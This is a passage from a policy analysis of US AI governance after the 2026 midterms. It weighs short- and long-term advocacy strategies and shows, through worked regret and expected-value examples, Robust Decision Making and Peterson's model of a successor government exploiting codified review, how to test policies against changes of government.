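| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races then undecided |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent $27.38 million on primaries, about half its total, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks mostly stopped supporting their candidates directly once the general election began. The networks' combined $117 million was about a quarter of what Elon Musk spent on the elections.

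Candidates did not always agree with the groups that spent money to support them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove only about 1% of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an October poll cited by the Cato Institute (2026), less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue.

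Question wording probably explains most of the gap. A voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about prices, and CBS News (2026) described the election as mainly a verdict on Trump and the economy. Buchanan's respondents did include AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans in the NBC poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

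Most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, though the size of the majority is less clear. NDTV Profit reports two-thirds nationally, while the Cato Institute cites state figures from 55% in Mississippi to 58% in Ohio.

Local votes on data centres were much more one-sided. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 ballot contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. The Cato Institute counts 21 restrictions in Ohio, so more than half of the 40 contests where limits won were probably there, and the votes are not a national sample.

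They are also poor evidence of support for the AI governance goals of 2023. When researchers asked people in August why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% mentioned distrust of AI or its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Someone who votes against a nearby data centre because of its noise may have no opinion about testing models for biological risks.

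### What Congress can do without the president

Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A veto affects some of Congress's powers much more than others.

| Power | Whose agreement it needs | Possible use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas | A committee, through its chair or a majority | Find out why the testing center stopped publishing assessments |
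| Blocking nominees | A Senate majority | Reject a proposed head of NIST |
| Annual spending bills | Both chambers, including 60 senators in practice, and the president | Raise or cut the center's budget |
| An ordinary AI law | The same | Require audits and incident reports |
| Overriding a veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | Pass the same law without the president |

If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would still need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to stop. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take

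- 67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators
- 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives.

Investigations are therefore likely to come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). They can only ask for now, but from January Democratic chairs can back such requests with subpoenas. Subpoenas would get information about past incidents but would not create a permanent duty to report new ones.

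Spending bills give Congress more leverage than ordinary bills, even though the president must sign both. A president who vetoes a large spending bill risks shutting down part of the government, so Democrats might get a few million dollars for AI testing into one that Trump signs for other reasons. They could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill.

Trump can veto bills that would impose new duties on developers or repeal his existing orders. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that these orders, including the one against state AI laws and the one creating a voluntary review of new models, stay in place after the election. But a veto can't help Trump pass a new law, so Democrats can block federal preemption of state laws by not passing a bill.

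National Law Review's analysis gives the best odds to bipartisan measures on children's online safety and chip exports, and it also lists the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as bipartisan. Democrats disagree among themselves about stricter rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Commerce Committee, wants NIST standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

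State legislatures can act even if Congress doesn't. Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state chambers, their first majority since before the 2010 elections, according to Bonatesta. The Cato Institute expects more state action if Congress stalls, and is worried because one state's rules on model development can affect companies everywhere.

### This president or the next?

A campaigner with limited time can try to influence the people now in power or work on policies that will outlast them. If the decisive period falls before January 2029, access to Trump and his advisers matters most, because they control the testing center, export controls and the government's response to an emergency. If it falls later, they will have left office, and a policy's durability matters more.

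A small calculation shows how the choice depends on timing. The scores are invented, and they measure how much good each strategy would do.

| Strategy | Decisive period before January 2029 | Decisive period later |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the current administration | 10 | 2 |
| Build a lasting law | 3 | 8 |

If p is the chance that the decisive period comes before January 2029, the two strategies are equally good when

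10p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 8(1 − p), so p = 6/13, or about 46%.

Persuading Trump is the better choice if the chance that the decisive period falls in his term is above 46%. Otherwise, a lasting law is better. Someone who treated the arrival of the automated coder as the decisive period, and accepted the mid-2028 median, would put that chance above 50% and concentrate on Trump. Someone who accepted the mid-2030 median instead would put it below 50% and probably favour the law.

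People in the debate don't usually describe their choice this way, but their arguments often fit one side. Frazier and Rozenshtein's defence of the voluntary framework drafted in May 2026, for example, is a case for taking what this administration will accept. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also wants early action, and told Giella that catastrophic risk was urgent and that the two parties needed to work together on bills such as the Kill Switch Act. Ansari's pause would also need Trump's signature, unless dozens of Republicans voted to override his veto. Anyone who wants binding federal rules before 2029 therefore has to win over either the president or much of his party.

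On the other hand, the next administration could reverse a policy, a concern Perry and Uuk raised in 2019, and this is a reason to put durability first. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, and MeriTalk reports similar calls for accountability from other new members. Such an agency could outlast several presidents. Senators elected in 2026 will serve until January 2033, after Metaculus's median forecast of October 2032 for a general AI system. Leading the Future has also said it will keep spending in 2028.

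Because laws take time to come into effect, there is reason to start on them early whichever side is right. New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each took effect about a year after being signed or passed. With the same delay, a federal law signed in mid-2027 would take effect in mid-2028, the earlier of the two median forecast dates for an automated coder. If the law waited for a new president and passed in mid-2029, it would take effect in mid-2030, the later median date.

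### Are the dates too uncertain to plan by?

The forecasts range from 2028 to 2050, and a sceptic could reasonably refuse to base any plan on them. Much of that range comes from different definitions of advanced AI, but the two-year gap within the AI Futures Project does not, and it is wide enough to change the decision. Where p is close to the break-even point, the forecasts can't determine which strategy to choose, and a campaigner would do better to consider which one already has more money and talent.

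The midterms have also made the forecasts harder to use, because election results can change the AI timeline as well as the government that has to deal with it. All the forecasts were made before 3 November, and restrictions on data centres could delay the milestones by limiting computing power. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that might affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Companies might build elsewhere instead. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, though Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

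A wide forecast still has some use. An analyst who sees a 30% chance of the decisive period coming before 2029 can't ignore the current administration, and one who puts the chance at 70% can't ignore the next. But the forecasts don't justify certainty about which administration will be in office during that period.

The other objection is that the choice is partly false, because decisions made now will limit what later governments can do. For example, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects data centre projects that already have approval, so a new local ban may not stop them. A large computing cluster approved in 2026 could still be training models under the president elected in 2032. In the terms used earlier for executive orders, this is outcome immutability. It applies even more strongly to published model weights, since nobody can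 recall every copy.

This objection is a reason to give the current administration more weight even on long timelines, but only for decisions that are hard to reverse. A voluntary review of new models is easy to end, so persuading Trump to improve it would bring little lasting benefit unless Congress or the companies kept the improved review going.

Future elections also affect what companies do today. After the midterms, Meta was reportedly assembling a bipartisan team to build closer ties with Democrats, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway had already distanced himself from Leading the Future in October. A company that expects stricter rules after 2028 has a reason to prepare for audits before anyone requires them. That reason will weaken if the Democrats look likely to lose, or if their 2028 candidate prefers lighter regulation. *What the midterm election results mean for the future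 of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) describes a party that won with both democratic socialists and moderates and has yet to decide which will lead it.

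## How can political turnover be built into a test of robustness?

The simplest way to include political turnover in a robustness test is to add a column to the scenario matrix for a future in which the next government opposes the policy. This can change which option looks best. To fill in the column, an analyst has to judge how likely such a government is and how much of each policy would remain after it. Some established methods can help with both judgments.

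### A worked example

Suppose a campaign group in the United States wants AI developers to report their largest training runs, but has enough staff to pursue only one of three options. The president is sympathetic and will leave office in two years. The figures in this example are invented.

- **Option A is an executive order.** The president can sign it at once, and it does 10 units of good while it lasts. A hostile successor would revoke it, leaving only some published guidance, worth 1.
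- **Option B is a federal statute with the same content.** It would stay in force under a hostile president but has only a 30% chance of passing, so its average value is 0.3 × 10 = 3 in every future.
- **Option C is a weaker duty in state law.** It reaches fewer companies, so it is worth 7. A hostile president could make it harder to enforce but could not repeal it, so it would still be worth 6.

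If AI timelines are short, the decisive period comes before the president leaves office, so it doesn't matter who the successor is. If timelines are long, that period comes under a successor who either continues the president's policy or opposes it.

The table also shows each option's *regret*, which is how far its score is below the best score in the same column. In the last future, C has the best score, 6, and A scores 1, so A's regret is 6 − 1 = 5.

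| Option | Short timelines | Long timelines, continuity | Long timelines, hostile successor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: executive order | 10 (regret 0) | 10 (regret 0) | 1 (regret 5) | 5 |
| B: federal statute | 3 (regret 7) | 3 (regret 7) | 3 (regret 3) | 7 |
| C: state law | 7 (regret 3) | 7 (regret 3) | 6 (regret 0) | 3 |

Without the hostile successor, A is the best option in every column, so an analyst whose grid covered only timelines would recommend the executive order. With the hostile successor included, a cautious analyst could apply minimax regret, which means picking the option whose largest regret is smallest, and would choose C.

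Minimax regret ignores how likely each future is. To take likelihood into account, let p be the chance of long timelines with a hostile successor. A and C each score the same in the other two futures, so their expected values are

A: 10(1 − p) + 1p = 10 − 9p

C: 7(1 − p) + 6p = 7 − p.

A is better when

10 − 9p > 7 − p, so 3 > 8p, so p < 0.375.

The executive order therefore has the better average result if the chance of the third future is below 37.5%. If all three futures are equally likely, A averages 7 against 6.67, although minimax regret still favours C. The group has to decide whether to care more about the average result or the worst shortfall, because calculation can't settle that.

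### What the answer depends on

Option B is a statute that either passes or fails, so its score of 3 describes neither outcome. If the analyst splits each future in two, one where the statute passes and one where it fails, the largest regrets become 9 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C. C is still the best choice, by a wider margin than before. In the original table, B would match C only if its chance of passing rose to 70%, because its regret in the first two columns would then be 10 − 7 = 3.

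Another weakness of regret is that adding a poor option can change the choice between two better ones. Suppose someone proposes an emergency power that would score 14 with short timelines and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 10, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score in the first column to 14, which increases C's largest regret to 7 and leaves A's at 5. The rule now selects A, though nothing about A or C has changed. An analyst should therefore check whether the result holds after removing implausible options.

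The group could also pursue both A and C if it found the staff. If their benefits aren't additive, the pair would score 10, 10 and 6, the best available in every column. The order would cover the next two years, and the state law would remain if a successor revoked the order.

### Using survival rates

Past policies can provide a first estimate of p. The studies of executive orders discussed earlier suggest that an opposing president has about a 20% chance of revoking an ordinary order. That is below 37.5% even if long timelines and a change of party are both certain, so an analyst who relied on the average would choose A. Trump's campaign promise to rescind Biden's order shows why the average should be only a starting point.

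Analysts also need to apply political risk to every option, including the one they expect to be safe. The 6 for option C allows for a hostile president but not for the state legislature changing its own law. Suppose the law faces a 5% risk each year, close to the rate for young federal programmes. Its chance of lasting four years unchanged is

0.95⁴ = 81%.

If any change to the law destroyed all of its value, C would score about 5.7 with long timelines and continuity, and 4.9 with a hostile successor. Its largest regret would rise to 4.3 while A's would fall to 3.9, so minimax regret would select A, the executive order. This assumption is harsh because an amended law usually keeps some of its value. But it shows that the case for C partly depends on having examined only A's political risks.

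### Robust Decision Making

Three columns are enough to show the principle but too few to show how results change with the assumptions. Robust Decision Making (RDM) uses a computer to test policies in hundreds or thousands of futures. It is meant for *deep uncertainty*, in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely different conditions are, or how to judge the outcome. RAND, an American research organisation, explains the term this way in *An Evolutionary Model of Industry Transformation and the Political Sustainability of Emission Control Policies* (2013).

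The method has four main steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the uncertainties, and analysts build a model that connects them.
2. The computer runs each policy through many combinations of assumptions, without treating any one combination as the forecast.
3. Analysts search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They compare the trade-offs, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and usually run the tests again.

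The worked example is simple enough to run a small version of the test by hand. In the table below, p is the chance that timelines are long and the successor is hostile. Each cell shows whether A or C has the higher expected value.

| Chance of long timelines | Hostile: 10% | Hostile: 30% | Hostile: 50% | Hostile: 70% | Hostile: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | A | A | A | A |
| 30% | A | A | A | A | A |
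| 50% | A | A | A | A | C |
| 70% | A | A | A | C | C |
| 90% | A | A | C | C | C |

The executive order loses in 6 of the 25 cells, and in all six both chances are at least 50%. Two people who disagree about timelines can therefore still agree on the order if neither thinks a hostile successor is likely. The count does not mean that the order has a 24% chance of being the wrong choice, because the cells are not assumed to be equally likely.

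The method has a long record in planning water supplies. The Colorado River provides water and power to nearly 40 million people, and in 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began a study of whether it could keep doing so until 2060. They tested the existing system against 23,508 futures, which combined river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. The lower basin was likely to run short if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought in which it averaged less than 13 million. Planners could prepare for those conditions without agreeing on how likely they were.

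*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) traces the bureau's interest in such methods to that study. Later planning for the river also varied the policy itself. Slides published by CWEMF (2024), a Californian forum on water modelling, chart the risk that Lake Powell, one of the river's two largest reservoirs, falls below 3,490 feet. Five of the chart's six lines assume that current policies continue, and one assumes a shift to a "no action" alternative. The chart treats the survival of a policy as an uncertainty alongside river flow and demand, though it does not model an election.

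### Putting politics inside the simulation

RAND's 2013 model goes further by making politics respond to policy. The government starts with a small carbon tax. Companies decide how much to invest in production and in research that can reduce either their emissions or their labour costs. They then form two lobbies, one for a high carbon price and one for a low price, and the government weighs their pressure when it sets the next tax. A company that has already invested in clean technology may want a higher tax because the tax hurts its competitors more.

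The model builds on Patashnik's finding that reforms last longer when they create groups with a reason to defend them. In runs with more than 20,000 sets of assumptions, emissions per unit of output generally fell fastest, and the high-price lobby was strongest, when research into clean technology offered better opportunities than research into saving labour.

Sparing established companies the full tax on their existing equipment made little difference, on average, to the speed of the cuts. The researchers had expected it to speed them up by weakening the low-price lobby, but it also gave new companies more reason to lobby for a low tax in order to compete.

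The article that followed, *The Effect of Near-Term Policy Choices on Long-Term Greenhouse Gas Transformation Pathways* (2015), found that emissions per unit of output fell faster when the government returned the tax revenue to companies in proportion to their market share, which gave them a reason to support the tax.

An AI policy could create defenders in a similar way. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would have required developers to hire licensed auditors, who would have lost business if Congress later repealed the law. Auditors might also lobby for expensive audits that do little for safety, or for rules that keep out competitors. A simulation could explore both possibilities, but it would need assumptions about how strongly AI companies and auditors influence governments, and there is little evidence to base them on.

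### Signposts and prepared changes

In *adaptive planning*, people act now, choose *signposts* to watch, and decide in advance how the plan will change in response to each warning. The Colorado study simulated such plans. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next project on a list that included water reuse, conservation and desalination.

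Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. In one simulated future, a plan with earlier triggers began its projects sooner and kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, but in a wetter future the same triggers could lead to spending on unnecessary projects.

A group planning for political change can start by writing down the assumptions that would ruin its plan if they failed. For a testing institute, one of these is that the next government will let it keep working. The group can try to make the assumption more likely to hold, for example by seeking support from both parties, and also prepare for it to fail. The triggers below are only illustrations.

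| What to watch | Trigger | Prepared change |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' promises | A leading candidate promises to revoke the policy | Ask a state legislator to introduce a bill drafted in advance |
| Published test results | Three months pass without a new assessment | Ask a congressional committee to request the unpublished ones |
| Access to models | A major developer releases a model the institute has not tested | Ask the developer to hire an independent evaluator |
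| Budget | A spending bill cuts the institute's money by a quarter | Give priority to the tests that no other body can run |

The prepared change must be quick enough to work. American parties usually confirm their presidential nominees in July or August, five or six months before the inauguration, but New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. A group that waited for the nomination before starting on a state law would probably be too late. Starting early doesn't guarantee success either, since Newsom vetoed California's first frontier safety bill about five weeks before the 2024 election.

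The backup also has to avoid the risk that threatens the original plan. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. A single decision in Washington could therefore stop testing at both the American center and the British institute that might replace it.

Political signposts are also harder to read than reservoir levels. Trump cancelled his order on model reviews on 21 May 2026 and signed almost the same text 12 days later. Anyone who abandoned a plan on the day of the cancellation would have acted too soon. A trigger that requires a change to last for some weeks would avoid that mistake but delay the response to a real reversal.

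### What exists for AI

No published study appears to have used robust decision making (RDM) to test an AI governance policy against changes of government. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI governance needs the method. People who try to agree on a forecast before planning may never do so, or may agree on one that turns out wrong. With RDM, they can compare how policies perform under each other's assumptions.

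AI companies already use some of the tools of adaptive planning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set capability levels at which they must strengthen their safeguards. Mengesha considers these triggers clear but notes that they mainly govern decisions within each company. They also depend on what models can do, so a change of government would not activate them.

The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry to coordinate organisations' plans. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. For each scenario, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a statement of what they would do, the threshold for doing it and the resources they had set aside. Organisations might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their threshold was met.

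The registry would cover technical, socio-economic and security scenarios. Someone could add a scenario in which a testing institute loses its legal authority, and ask companies whether they would still submit models to outside evaluators. Few companies would want to offend a future government by answering in public, but Mengesha would allow the public authority running the registry to restrict access to the filings. The larger difficulty is that a hostile government could close a publicly run registry along with the institute.

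Building an RDM model for AI policy would also be harder than building one for a river. Engineers can check a model of the Colorado against decades of measurements, but nobody has comparable data on how a reporting duty changes the risk of an AI catastrophe. RDM can work with models too uncertain for forecasting, but its results still depend on which uncertainties the analysts include. If they leave out a hostile successor, running the model thousands of times will not show how a policy would fare under one.

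### A short checklist

A small organisation can learn much of what it needs without a simulation by asking four questions about each policy:

1. Who can end it?
2. What would ending it cost them?
3. Who would defend it?
4. What would remain if it ended?

The table applies them to three American policies as they stood when they faced an unsympathetic administration.

| Policy | Who can end it? | At what cost? | Who would defend it? | What would remain? |
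|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal compute reporting | The president alone | A signature | Almost nobody | Published guidance and one confidential survey |
| Federal testing center | The Commerce Secretary or the White House | Loss of expert staff and access to models | Officials worried about new models | Published test methods and the staff's experience |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature and governor; Congress could override it | A public vote | State legislators and safety groups | Safety plans that companies have already published |

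The answer to the last question is the score for the matrix's hostile column. In the worked example, the executive order scores 1 for the guidance that would remain. The first three questions help estimate how likely that column's scenario is. If one official can easily end a policy and nobody would object, its survival depends almost entirely on that official's opinion of it.

Analysts should also ask these questions about each of the policy's main functions, because a government can stop one function without ending the policy. In June 2026, the administration kept the testing center open but stopped it from publishing its assessments. This let the administration keep the center's staff and access to models, which it would have lost by closing the center.

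### When a successor keeps the policy and misuses it

So far, the worst a hostile successor could do was end the policy. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a successor who keeps the inherited procedures and exploits them. The paper is about governments' own use of AI, for example to help decide cases or check whether official actions follow the rules, not the regulation of AI developers. But the problem it describes could affect any lasting system of oversight.

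An agency that uses AI needs to show that its decisions are lawful, so it sets fixed criteria, keeps records and reviews each proposed action, which either passes or gets flagged. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface" (he does not mean alignment in the sense of AI safety). Fixed criteria help overseers spot an illegal act, but they also help an insider, who can submit one version of a plan after another and learn from each refusal until a harmful version passes.

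The model has three stages. Safeguards come first, because they take years to build. The government then chooses how widely to use AI-assisted review (its scale, x) and how standardised to make it (its codification, s). Finally, a successor inherits the system and is either democratic or autocratic. An autocrat can break the rules openly, with a chance of success F₀, or look for harmful actions that pass review. In the main version of the model, the chance that this second approach succeeds is

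1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

Here μ₀ is the weakness that would exist without standardised review, and η measures how much scale and codification add to it. Better safeguards reduce both. The chance that the autocrat succeeds in at least one of the two ways is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

More codification reduces F₀ because clear rules and records make open violations easier to detect, but it also increases μ. The invented figures below use μ₀ = 0.1, η = 1 and x = 0.8.

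| Codification (s) | Success by open violation (F₀) | Success within the rules | Success in at least one way (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 23% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 39% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 52% | 59% |

The first increase in codification lowers the total risk because it prevents many open violations. The second increase raises it because few open violations remain and the review has become easier to learn. Peterson proves that, under his assumptions, the effect of further codification changes direction at most once.

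In his model, the chance of success within the rules rises with scale and codification and falls with better safeguards. Pressure to cut costs or work faster can also push a government past the level of risk it considers acceptable if its safeguards don't improve at the same time. An extension of the model suggests that later democratic governments may repair only part of the damage, because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

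These results depend on several assumptions:

- The law leaves some actions in a grey area, and codification does not shrink that area quickly enough to remove the opportunity.
- Reviews are consistent enough for an insider to learn from them.
- Each further step in codification prevents fewer open violations than the last.
- Safeguards stay fixed while the government expands its use of AI.
- The government that adopts the system acts in good faith and cares about what a successor might do with it.

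The main model also leaves out officials who refuse orders or leak documents, though Peterson discusses how they can disrupt an abuse of power. He has not tested the model on data. He predicts that, after a change of government, agencies that use AI more widely and with more standardised criteria will approve more actions that are publicly contested. Researchers could check this by comparing agencies before and after an election.

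When Peterson separates what helps overseers from what helps insiders, better records either reduce the risk or leave it unchanged, so the model is not an argument against keeping records. As protections, he suggests limiting how many versions an official can submit, keeping the reviewers separate from the people who carry out the action, and letting courts or other bodies reverse abuses quickly.

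A policy's score on a robustness test can therefore fall below zero while the policy is still in force. An abusive government could use an office that reviews AI models before release to delay the products of companies that criticise the president. This danger is simpler than the one Peterson models, because officials would not need to learn a hidden boundary, but the survival of the office makes both possible. An analyst who gives a policy full marks for lasting should also ask how the worst plausible successor would use its powers.

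### Should a policy be hard to reverse?

Voters are entitled to change their minds, and a test that rewards policies for surviving an election can treat voters as a threat. Trump promised to rescind Biden's order and then won. If Biden's officials had made the order irreversible, they would have denied voters something the winning candidate had offered them. The policy's supporters may also be wrong about its effects. If an early AI rule turned out to do net harm, being able to repeal it quickly would be valuable.

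This objection is much stronger against some forms of durability than others. A later majority can repeal an ordinary statute, which only prevents one official from ending the policy alone. A state law that outlasts a hostile president also reflects the choice of that state's voters, who elected the people who passed it and can replace them. But a policy whose results nobody can undo gives later voters no such choice. Paying companies to support a policy, as in the climate model, falls in between, because their lobbying may keep the policy in place after most voters have turned against it.

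A direct answer to the objection is a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Under Representative Lieu's bill, the section on the federal testing center would have expired after six years. If a similar law passed in mid-2027, it would come up for renewal in mid-2033, after two presidential elections and three House elections. By then, legislators would also know far more about AI than they do now.

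A sunset clause makes a law easier for its opponents to end. Repealing an AI law would normally take 60 Senate votes, a House majority and the president's signature, but if the law had a sunset clause, 41 senators could let it expire by blocking its renewal. A sunset clause therefore suits a policy whose value is uncertain better than one that must be in force at a particular moment, especially if that moment might come just after the expiry date.

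Cross-party design is meant to make reversal unattractive while leaving it possible. If both parties help to write a policy, a new government has less reason to end it, and voters can still demand a change. South Korea's AI Basic Act survived a change of president partly because the incoming president's party had already voted for it. However, policies written this way are usually weaker. In the worked example, the group would give up 3 units in the first two futures by choosing C over A, and a compromise between parties might sacrifice about as much. Agreement can also break down as the parties change, so they need to renew it even when the law itself doesn't need renewal.

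Another reply is that voters can't hold a government responsible for a reversal they don't know about. Nobody campaigned on stopping the testing center from publishing its assessments. A law could let the government end publication only after announcing the decision, giving reasons and waiting 60 days. This would protect voters' right to judge the change as well as the policy itself. It would not stop a determined government with a majority, and it shouldn't if the majority has public support.

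Some supporters of strict AI policy might argue that a catastrophe would take away every later choice, so today's voters should accept limits for the sake of future voters. This is a serious argument for rules against irreversible harm, but its strength depends on how likely the harm is and how well the rule would prevent it, which experts disagree about most. A permanent rule could also be an irreversible mistake. An analyst can account for this by including a future in which the policy proves harmful and scoring how easily a later government could correct it. A policy that nobody could repeal would score badly in at least that future.
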